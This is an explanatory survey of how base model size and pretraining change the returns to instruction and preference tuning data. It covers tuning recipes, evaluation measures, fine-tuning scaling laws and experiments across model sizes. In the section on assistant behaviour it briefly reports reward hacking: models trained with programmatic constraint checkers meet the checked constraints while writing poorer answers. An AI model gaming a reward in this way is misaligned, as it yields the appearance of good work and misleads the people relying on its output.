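# How base model size changes the returns to instruction and preference data

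## What the question means and how it can be measured

Developers make an AI assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In the second, they adjust the base model with a far smaller amount of instruction data, which pairs prompts with good answers, and preference data, which records which of several answers to a prompt people judged better. Base models differ in their number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), which is called their size, and in the amount of pretraining text. A larger or longer-pretrained base model might need fewer instruction and preference examples to become a good assistant. It might also gain more or less from each additional batch.

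The answer bears on how much of an assistant's behaviour is already in the base model and how much annotation future models will need.

Much of the interest in this question goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 curated examples. People rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Yet instruction datasets have kept growing. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a figure of about 10,000 examples for the standard 2022 recipe and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Base models improved a good deal over those two years, but developers also began tuning for more skills, including mathematics and coding. The hundredfold growth alone is therefore weak evidence of how better base models change the returns to instruction data.

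### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other irrelevant text of the kind found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, has the same fact but uses it differently, naming Bush, giving his dates in office and then stopping.

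*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the sequence of training steps that much later work follows. These steps turned GPT-3, a family of OpenAI base models, into InstructGPT.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on instruction data. Contractors wrote the answers to about 13,000 prompts. The training loss usually covers only the answer tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions.

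To produce the preference data, labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the "number of examples" in a preference dataset can vary severalfold depending on whether one counts prompts or comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer they had replaced with one that gives a single score. Training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

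The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what it was trained on. RLHF therefore involves two model sizes, the policy's and the reward model's. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when the policy had 175 billion parameters, so "model size" in RLHF is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which model.

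Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that under the RLHF objective the policy already implies a reward for each answer. That reward is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry rule gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs.

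All these methods can either update every parameter or use LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added parameters.

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI reported that its tuning procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and inferred that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert accepts a similar view of light tuning but thinks it fits less well now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute used to train leading models.

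### What counts as assistant behaviour

The most basic measure of assistant behaviour is whether the model answers the request at all. The labellers who assessed InstructGPT recorded whether each output failed to follow the correct instruction and, separately, whether it met any explicit constraint, such as a two-paragraph limit.

Constraint following has since become a separate test. IFEval, the most popular version, uses 25 constraint templates that short programs can check, so it needs no human judgement. The other common measure is preference. A judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better of two answers, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Size alone does little to raise this score. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model.

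These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model further with reinforcement learning, using programs to check the constraints and supply the reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a preference test with a language model as judge, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that other models trained this way also tend to satisfy the constraints but write poor answers.

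The choice of measure also changes how much data a model seems to need. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), small selected subsets of a dataset improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset consistently gave better results on IFEval. Someone who looked only at the knowledge and answer quality scores would conclude that most of the data was unnecessary.

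### Three quantities

Even after a researcher chooses a measure, the effect of base model size on tuning can mean its effect on any of three quantities. The *score at fixed data* is the model's score after tuning on a given number of examples. The *examples needed* is the number of examples the model requires to reach a given score. The *gain per doubling* is how many points the score rises when the number of examples doubles.

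The scores in this table are invented.

| Tuning examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 64 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 68 |

The large model scores higher in every row, and it reaches 60 with 1,000 examples, while the small model needs 4,000. But each doubling of the tuning data adds 10 points to the small model's score and only 4 to the large model's. It would be true to say either that the large model is four times as data-efficient or that it gains less than half as much from each doubling, but a reader who saw only one of these statements would get the wrong idea about the other.

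A large model can need fewer examples than a small one to reach a given score and still gain as much from each doubling of the data. Suppose the large model had scored 60, 70 and 80. It would still need only a quarter as many examples as the small model to reach 60, but each doubling would add 10 points for both models.

The ratio of examples needed also depends on the target score. To reach 68, the large model needs 4,000 examples and the small one, if its trend holds, needs about 7,000, so the fourfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. At least one of the trends must soon break, because at 16,000 examples they would put the small model ahead, 80 to 76.

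The gain can be measured in points or as a percentage of the starting score, and the choice can change which model gained more. A model that climbs from 10 to 12 gains 2 points, or 20%, while one that climbs from 50 to 55 gains 5 points, or 10%. Researchers who fit scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size and data) often use excess loss instead of test scores. Excess loss is the prediction error above a floor that no amount of data or size removes. The score at zero examples, from which the gain is measured, also depends on how one prompts the untuned model.

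### Larger and more heavily pretrained

Model size and the number of pretraining tokens can vary independently, but in released families they usually rise together. Google trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, the 9-billion model on 8 trillion and the 27-billion model on 13 trillion, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Tuning all three on the same examples therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of pretraining tokens.

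Some families do hold the amount of pretraining text constant. The five models of *Neurograf v1* (2026), a Romanian-first family, range from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, and each had a budget of about 131 billion tokens. Tokens per parameter therefore fall from 791 for the smallest model to 22 for the largest. It's not obvious whether total tokens or tokens per parameter matters for tuning, so it's unclear whether to treat the five as equally pretrained or the smallest as by far the most heavily pretrained.

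The reverse comparison, between models of one size trained on different amounts of text, is easy to find but unreliable. SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M have the same number of parameters and were pretrained on 600 billion and 2 trillion tokens, respectively. But public models also differ in data, architecture and tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens), according to *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which compares the two. Among 1-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 was trained on 4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion. Meta also trained the Llama model to match the predictions of two larger Llama models, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), so the two models differ in more than the number of tokens. Checkpoints saved during a single pretraining run make a cleaner comparison.

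### Confounds

A large model may show a low gain per doubling because it already gets most of the test right and has few points left to win. Large models reach this point before small ones. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many leading models, some as small as 2 billion parameters, score above 80% on IFEval. They wrote a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, and in 2025 leading models scored below 50% on it. The same model can therefore appear to have little or much room to improve, depending on the test. Part of the IFEval figure probably reflects training aimed at the test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the tuning data of SmolLM3, a small open model, included items built on IFEval's rules.

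Preference measures have a ceiling as well, because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This means a reward model given only the prompt and the answers can match a single labeller's choice at most about 84% of the time, however large it is.

Tuning settings are harder to spot in a published table. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size sets how many examples each update uses. If researchers choose these settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, they may be measuring how well the settings transfer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used one learning rate for every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters but varied the batch size, which they had found to matter a lot with small datasets. With 1,000 examples and three passes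 over them, their smaller models made 375 updates and their 70-billion-parameter models about 94. It is unclear whether making fewer updates helped or hurt the large models.

Judges can reward style. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on mathematics. The LIMA model got 14.7% of the answers right and the mathematics model 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's responses 84.4% of the time. Judges respond to length, for example. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of this bias varies by judge. Of five judge models, three favoured padded answers, one was close to neutral and one, Claude,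 leaned towards shorter answers. If a model picks up the favoured style from a few hundred examples, its judged score will flatten early, and further data will look worthless even while its accuracy is still rising.

Comparisons across model families mix the effect of size with that of pretraining data. The curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted for school mathematics give scores, after 1,000 examples, of about 48 for Llama 3 8B, 33 for Mistral 7B and 15 for Llama 2 7B. These models are almost the same size, but the highest score is about three times the lowest. Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could therefore appear to show nearly any effect of size.

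Finally, a stronger model often writes the tuning data. Most of Tülu 3's million instruction examples are synthetic, drawn from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and other models. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes how Google used larger "teacher" models to guide both the pretraining and tuning of Gemma 3. Examples from a teacher can pass on some of its skill along with the format of an answer, but a base model already close to the teacher's level has less of that skill left to learn than a weak one. Its gain per doubling would then be low because of who wrote the examples, and better examples might raise it.

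## Scaling laws that trade model size against fine-tuning data

A fitted formula that includes both base model size and the number of tuning examples can be used to calculate the score at a fixed amount of data, the number of examples needed to reach a given score, and the gain from doubling the data. Researchers have fitted several such formulas since 2021, and in each one a larger base model needs fewer examples to reach the same score. The formulas give very different estimates of how many fewer, and a good part of the difference comes from their mathematical form rather than from the models.

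### Pretraining counted as fine-tuning data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining can replace. (Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a narrower dataset, and SFT is one form of it.) They trained one group of models on Python code from scratch. They fine-tuned two other groups on Python, one after pretraining on English text and the other after pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They varied both model size and the amount of Python over about four orders of magnitude, and scored each model by its loss on Python it had not seen.

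Suppose a pretrained model is fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach the same loss, and the additional amount is the *effective data transferred*, D_T. In the paper's example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, and D_T was roughly 1,000 times that amount.

As long as Python was scarce, one formula described D_T well:

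D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding the vocabulary and position embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 475 times the amount of Python it was trained on. That is about half the value in the illustration, so the law describes trends well but is less accurate for single cases.

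Increasing the parameter count tenfold multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4. Increasing the Python fine-tuning data a hundredfold multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3. Hernandez and colleagues therefore say that a tenfold increase in model size is worth about a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. With these exponents, matching the larger model would take 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130, times as much data.

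This exchange rate is measured in effective data, and equal effective data may not mean equal loss, because D_T compares each model with a from-scratch model of its own size. When data are scarce, though, equal effective data does mean nearly equal loss. From-scratch models trained on a small, fixed amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, so models of different sizes reached about the same loss. Pretrained models given the same small dataset kept improving with size.

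The exponent of 0.18 also means that doubling the Python data increases the effective data by only 13%, whatever the model's size.

With text and code in the pretraining mix, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096. Ten times the parameters still multiplied the effective data by 2.4, but doubling the Python data now added only 7% to it, so the exchange rate rose from 130 to about 9,000. A high exchange rate can therefore reflect a small benefit from extra examples rather than a large benefit from model size.

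The formula applies only to what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime. For each model size, they estimated how much Python data the model would need to reach 99% of its performance with unlimited Python data, and they set the regime's upper limit at a tenth of that amount. Above that limit, the formula stopped fitting the results, especially for models pretrained partly on code.

Pretraining could even do harm when fine-tuning data were plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models of about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Small pretrained models failed to catch up with those trained from scratch even when given 10 or 100 times the data that should have been ample for their size. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, suggesting that pretraining can leave the parameters in a state that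 is hard to change with later training. They did not test whether better training settings would fix the problem, and they acknowledge that large models might behave differently. The effect appeared only when fine-tuning data were abundant for the model's size, so it probably doesn't matter for a large base model tuned on a few thousand instructions.

Some features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to assistants. The training settings came from earlier pretraining work, and training on the smallest datasets ended before the learning rate had finished warming up. The fine-tuning was ordinary next-token prediction on code, without prompts paired with desired answers. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would hold for supervised or reinforcement learning.

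### A law in which size and data multiply

Transfer to Python compares each model with a from-scratch twin, which nobody has for a modern assistant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, dropped the twin and fitted the loss itself. They pretrained base models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one set on English and German and another on English and Chinese. They then tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese, or to summarise articles in four languages. Their law is

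L = A · X^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

where L is the test loss, D is the number of tuning examples and E is the floor. X stands for either the number of parameters or the number of pretraining tokens, each with its own fitted A and α. The letters have changed places since the transfer law: α now belongs to the base model and β to the examples.

For the loss to stay at a fixed target as model size X grows, the excess loss A · X^(−α) · D^(−β) must stay constant. D^β is then proportional to X^(−α), so the number of fine-tuning examples needed, D, falls in proportion to X^(−α/β).

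For full tuning on English–German translation, the exponent α was 0.52 for model size, and the exponent β for fine-tuning data was 0.15. Increasing the parameters tenfold therefore cuts the fine-tuning examples needed by a factor of 10^(0.52/0.15), or about 2,900, and doubling them cuts the examples by a factor of 11. For pretraining tokens, α was 0.21, so increasing the tokens tenfold cuts the examples needed by a factor of 10^(0.21/0.15), or about 25.

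The same calculation for the other tasks, and for LoRA, gives very different answers.

| Task and method | α (size) | α (pretraining tokens) | β (examples) | Saving from 10× size | Saving from 10× tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, full tuning | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 2,900× | 25× |
| English–Chinese, full tuning | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 270× | 16× |
| Summaries, full tuning | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 570× | 18× |
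| English–German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 28,000× | 170× |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 2.5 trillion× | 16 million× |
| Summaries, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.03 | 4,600× | 270× |

In every row, model size has a larger exponent than pretraining tokens, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger base model is better for fine-tuning than one pretrained for longer. The evidence for the token exponent is weaker, though. The model sizes span a factor of 16, but the token counts span a factor of only about 3.4, so the savings from ten times the tokens are extrapolations. The token counts are also all for the 1-billion-parameter model and come from checkpoints partway through pretraining, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge are an imperfect substitute for finished models.

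The 2,900-fold saving is also an extrapolation, because it implies a dataset far smaller than any used for full tuning in this experiment. Full tuning on English–German used between 100,000 and 4.5 million examples, a 45-fold range. According to the law, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,500 examples to match a 1-billion-parameter model tuned on all 4.5 million. The runs are consistent with a large saving, but they don't establish whether it is 2,900-fold or, say, 300-fold. Rounding in the published exponents alone allows any value from 2,100 to 4,200.

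Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size on the 1-billion-parameter model and used the same values for every model size. If those settings suited the larger models less well, the true effect of size is larger than the fitted effect.

### The gain per doubling depends on the formula

Under this law, doubling the number of fine-tuning examples removes a fixed share of the excess loss. For full tuning on English–German, that share is 1 − 2^(−0.15), or about 10%, at every model size. But a model ten times larger starts with only 10^(−0.52), or about 30%, of the smaller model's excess loss, so its absolute gain per doubling is about 70% smaller.

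With a million examples, the fitted law predicts an excess loss of 0.32 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.095 for a 10-billion-parameter one. Another million examples would lower the loss by 0.031 for the small model and by 0.009 for the large one.

Now suppose that size and data contribute separate terms that add:

L = A · X^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

Doubling the examples then changes only the middle term, which does not contain X, so the absolute gain per doubling is the same for every base model. Larger models still need fewer examples to reach a given loss, but only down to a minimum. Even for an infinitely large model, whose first term vanishes, there must be enough examples to reduce B · D^(−β) to the gap between the target loss and E.

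The choice between these formulas therefore largely determines the conclusion about whether more data helps less on a larger base model. Zhang and colleagues tested both by fitting them to part of their results and predicting the rest. On English–German translation, averaged over full tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning (which trains only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input), the multiplicative law had a mean error of 0.0048 when X was model size, against 0.0079 for the additive law. When X was pretraining tokens, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0068 and 0.0069 respectively.

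The averages hide a clearer pattern in the results for full tuning.

| Full tuning | Size: multiplicative | Size: additive | Tokens: multiplicative | Tokens: additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.0052 | 0.012 | 0.0057 | 0.0048 |
| English–Chinese | 0.0075 | 0.021 | 0.0020 | 0.0026 |
| Summaries | 0.0066 | 0.0072 | 0.0090 | 0.0062 |

For model size, the multiplicative law predicted better than the additive law on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on the two translation tasks. For pretraining tokens, the additive law predicted better on two of the three. With LoRA, the additive law predicted better for model size on English–German, narrowly, and on summaries, where its lead was large enough to put it ahead on the average over methods (0.013 to 0.014).

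I would not lean hard on any one of these numbers.

The held-out runs include only one unseen model size, 16 billion parameters, and pretraining was unstable for the English–Chinese model of that size. Still, the evidence suggests that with full tuning, a larger base model gains less in absolute terms from each doubling of the fine-tuning data. It is still unclear whether longer pretraining has the same effect.

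### When more examples hardly help

The 2.5 trillion in the table is so large because the calculation divides by β, which was only 0.025 with LoRA on English–Chinese. At that value, doubling the examples removed less than 2% of the excess loss, so a small model would need an implausible number of them to make up for its size. Taken literally, the law also implies that a model with 10 billion parameters needs far less than one example to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000.

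This ratio is also extremely sensitive to errors in β. If the true β were 0.05 instead of 0.025, the saving would drop from a factor of 2.5 trillion to 1.6 million. An error of that size is quite possible, because the LoRA datasets ran only from 8,000 to 100,000 examples and Zhang and colleagues report noisy results on small datasets.

Summarisation shows a milder version of the same pattern. Moving from full tuning to LoRA cuts the size exponent by more than half, from 0.24 to 0.11, yet the factor by which a tenfold larger model reduces the examples needed grows eightfold. This happens because LoRA weakens the effect of the number of examples even more than the effect of size. When β is small, more data of the same kind won't help much at any model size, and the ratio of examples needed is best ignored.

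### A limit on what longer pretraining saves

Zhang and colleagues' law puts no limit on the savings from pretraining: each tenfold increase in tokens cuts the English–German examples by another factor of 25. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a formula that allows for one:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the *transfer gap*, the part of the difficulty that remains no matter how long pretraining lasts. The formula has no term for harm from very long pretraining.

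To hold the loss constant, f must change in proportion to (A · p^(−α) + G)^(1/β). As p grows, A · p^(−α) shrinks towards zero, leaving only G inside the brackets. If G is above zero, unlimited further pretraining can therefore cut the fine-tuning data needed by at most a finite factor of ((A · p^(−α) + G) / G)^(1/β).

Barnett took 15 checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets. The last checkpoint came after 143,000 steps. Putting the fitted values into the expression above gives the most that pretraining beyond that point could save:

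| Fine-tuning data | G | β | Largest further saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 1.07× |
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 1.2× |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.8× |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 3.4× |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 40× |

For the encyclopedia, a set of biographies GPT-3.5 wrote for a fictional world, going from 14,300 to 143,000 pretraining steps cut the data needed by a factor of 1.9. Further pretraining could cut it by at most another factor of 1.2, which makes sense because web text doesn't contain facts about people who do not exist. For mathematics papers, the limit is loose and may not exist, because the confidence interval for G reaches down to zero. The small β there also inflates the ratio.

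Barnett's results may extend to assistants. A developer's preferred tone or house rules resemble the invented biographies because pretraining text cannot supply them, while the ability to explain a theorem resembles the mathematics papers. But Barnett tested neither, and he used very small fine-tuning sets. He speculates that larger models have smaller transfer gaps, in which case a larger base model would raise the limit on how much fine-tuning data pretraining can save. He studied only one model size, so his experiments do not test this.

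### Pre-learned data and the slow start

All the formulas so far assume that loss follows a power law from the first examples onward. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that it often does not. They tuned 30 models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on three datasets, repeatedly doubling the number of examples from 200 to 1.6 million. The datasets were English–Chinese translation, headline writing, and FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. The loss fell slowly at first, and the curve steepened into the usual power law only after a number of examples that depended on the model and the task.

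A plain power law with a floor cannot do this. On logarithmic axes its slope can only stay constant or flatten. Lin and colleagues therefore added a term:

L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l is the *pre-learned data size*, the amount of the task's data that pretraining has in effect already supplied. While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples barely change the sum, so the loss barely changes. Once D^β is much larger, D_l becomes negligible and the loss follows the power law again. With the same number of fitted constants, this formula had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older one.

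Because of this slow start, the gain per doubling measured on a small pilot dataset can be misleading. The first few doublings may produce little improvement in a model that would improve considerably with later ones.

The formula has no term for model size, so it can't show whether D_l grows with the base model, as one might expect. Lin and colleagues leave that question to future work. D_l is also hard to interpret alone. With the other constants fixed, a larger D_l makes the slow start last longer, yet Lin and colleagues observed that stronger models left the slow phase sooner. The other constants must therefore differ between models too, so D_l alone can't measure how much a base model has already learned.

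Their raw results say more about size than the formula does. These are the FLAN test losses of two models from OPT, a family of open models from Meta:

| FLAN examples | OPT-350M | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.203 | 2.021 |
| 12,800 | 2.686 | 1.865 |
| 204,800 | 2.131 | 1.770 |
| 819,200 | 1.805 | 1.720 |
| 1,638,400 | 1.663 | 1.697 |

With 200 examples, the large model beat the small model trained on 204,800, a more than thousandfold saving in data, measured without extrapolation. But over the whole range, each doubling of the data lowered the small model's loss by 0.12 on average and the large model's by only 0.025, and by the last row the small model was ahead. The large model therefore needs over a thousand times fewer examples than the small one to reach a loss of 2.02, but more to reach 1.70.

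Neither the multiplicative nor the additive law can produce such a crossing, because in both a larger model has a lower loss at every amount of data. Either those laws fail for instruction data or something went wrong with the large model, and there is reason to suspect the second. On English–Chinese translation, with 1.6 million examples, OPT-6.7B ended with a loss of 1.738, about twice the small model's 0.881, which is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for each model, but they tried lower learning rates on the larger ones, so OPT-6.7B's weights may have changed too little during training. In the GPT-2 family the curves did not cross, but the gap between the 124-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models shrank from 1.08 at 200 examples to 0.24 at 1.6 million.

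### A multimodal law from 2026

More recent work has moved from loss to benchmark accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied SFT that teaches a text model to answer questions about images. They tuned 60 language models of 50 million to 8 billion parameters and evaluated 1,560 checkpoints. For the models whose pretraining data they knew, they fitted

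P = A − B/N^α − C/D_pre^β − E/D_SFT^γ

where P is average accuracy, N is model size, and D_pre and D_SFT are the numbers of pretraining and tuning tokens. This is an additive law, so a doubling of the tuning data adds the same number of points whatever the base model. That is an assumption of the formula and not a finding. Zhang, Yu and colleagues themselves expect the tuning data needed to depend on size and pretraining in some more complicated way, and say that they do not know what way. Their plots also show something that the formula cannot express: the models of up to 1 billion parameters reached a peak and then lost accuracy with further tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter models did not.

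For released models with unknown pretraining data, the base model's scores on text benchmarks of commonsense, reasoning and inference replace the pretraining term in the formula. With those scores included, the exponent for size fell to 0.0016, which means size had almost no effect. A second set of experiments on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters also gave a very small exponent. Size seems to help mainly by producing a more capable base model, so a small model should tune about as well as a larger one with the same benchmark scores.

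They also tried a version in which accuracy depends on the product N · D_SFT. Because both quantities have the same exponent, ten times the parameters replaces exactly ten times the tuning data when the benchmark scores are held constant. This figure leaves out any effect that model size has on accuracy through the benchmark scores, so it isn't comparable to the 2,900 for translation.

### Loss and the quality of answers

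Apart from the multimodal work, these laws predict loss on code, translations, summaries or other text. Even for translation, loss does not always track quality. Zhang and colleagues (2024) report correlations between test loss and automatic quality scores, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Most were stronger than −0.9, but for full tuning on English–German across model sizes, the correlation was only −0.18. The 2,900-fold saving comes from that same setting, so it may hold for loss but not for translation quality.

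In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to translate. When the pretraining text covered both languages, more pretraining improved both the loss and the translation scores. When the pretraining text matched the task less well, as with English-only text for English–French translation, and the fine-tuning set was fairly small, more pretraining still lowered the loss smoothly, but the translation scores fluctuated or got worse. With a large enough translation dataset, pretraining added little or nothing to quality.

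Loss is a less direct measure of assistant behaviour than of translation quality. A request for advice has many good answers, and the loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the one in the dataset. FLAN is the closest of these datasets to an assistant's training data, but three of the four FLAN examples that Lin and colleagues print have a single word or number as the answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their choice of translation and summarisation may have biased the comparison between model size and pretraining data, and that large, diverse pretraining data could matter more for creative writing. Testing this would require fine-tuning models of several sizes on chat datasets of several sizes, with people or other models judging the answers.

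## The same instruction data given to models of several sizes

The simplest way to study the effect of base model size is to tune several models on the same dataset. This gives each model's score at a fixed amount of data, but not its gain from doubling the data, because every model sees the same number of examples. It also gives at most a bound on how many examples a small model needs to match a larger one. If a small model tuned on 10,000 examples still scores below a larger untuned model, it needs more than 10,000 to catch up, but the experiment does not show how many more, or whether any number would be enough.

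When researchers also test the untuned models, they can calculate the total gain, which is the tuned score minus the untuned score. This is different from the gain per doubling of the data. A model that gains 10 points from its first hundred examples and nothing from the next ten thousand has the same total gain as one that gains 10 points steadily over all of them, but only the second is likely to benefit from more data.

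### Eighty examples and eight model sizes

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tuned eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on just 80 questions and answers. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and science, and the other ten covered subjects where the models had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer composed the answers to fit positions Solaiman and Dennison had set out in advance, for example that a model should not diagnose illnesses and should treat beauty as subjective. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they tuned a control version of each model on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia.

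They then asked every model 40 new questions on sensitive subjects. People who did not know which model wrote an answer rated it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, and a classifier scored its toxicity. The tuned models earned higher ratings than the base models, and their ratings rose with model size. Tuning raised the largest model's average rating over the eight subjects from 2.88 to 3.92. The gain was 1.80 points on questions about human characteristics but only 0.21 on terrorism.

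Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled one in the tuning data. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the models drew on pretraining text that expressed similar views. If so, larger models may respond more strongly because they learned more from that text.

On toxicity, the control models fell between the base models and the tuned ones, so good prose alone accounted for some of the improvement. But the snippets contained no questions and answers, so some of the tuned models' advantage over the controls may come from learning to answer questions rather than from the positions in the answers.

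The largest base model was also the most toxic, so its toxicity may have fallen furthest because it had the most room to improve. But this does not explain why it ended up the least toxic of all after tuning, so the advantage of size seems to be real.

Solaiman and Dennison also suggest that as models grow exponentially, the number of examples needed should fall linearly. Their experiment can't test this, because all eight models received the same 80 pairs. They varied the number of examples only in small preliminary runs with the 175-billion-parameter model, where punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. A 125-million-parameter model might have levelled off at 30 examples or at 600. These measures are also weak evidence of whether an answer takes the intended position, which could need more examples.

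### A minimum size that moved

Instruction tuning can also make small models worse at tasks they weren't tuned on. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They tested the tuned model, FLAN, only on kinds of task absent from its tuning data. To study size, they tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. The two largest models improved substantially on the unfamiliar tasks, while the three smallest got worse.

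Wei and colleagues offer capacity as a possible explanation. Learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's spare capacity, leaving it less able to do other tasks. A large model would have capacity left over to also learn the general skill of following instructions.

Later results count against that explanation, which implies that adding more tasks should hurt small models even more. In 2022, Google researchers tuned two more groups of models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, on 1,836 tasks. Flan-T5 comes in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters (*Transformer models*, 2023). In a follow-up, *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues tuned all five sizes on random subsets of the tasks, starting with 8. They measured performance on unfamiliar tasks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. At every size except the smallest, the score kept rising up to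 the full collection. Even the 250-million-parameter model kept improving, though it was about a thirtieth the size of the largest model that tuning had harmed in 2021.

The experiment did find signs that small models have limited capacity, but on tasks that were in the tuning data. Scores on those tasks peaked when the data included around 200 tasks, then fell as more were added. Larger models peaked later and lost less.

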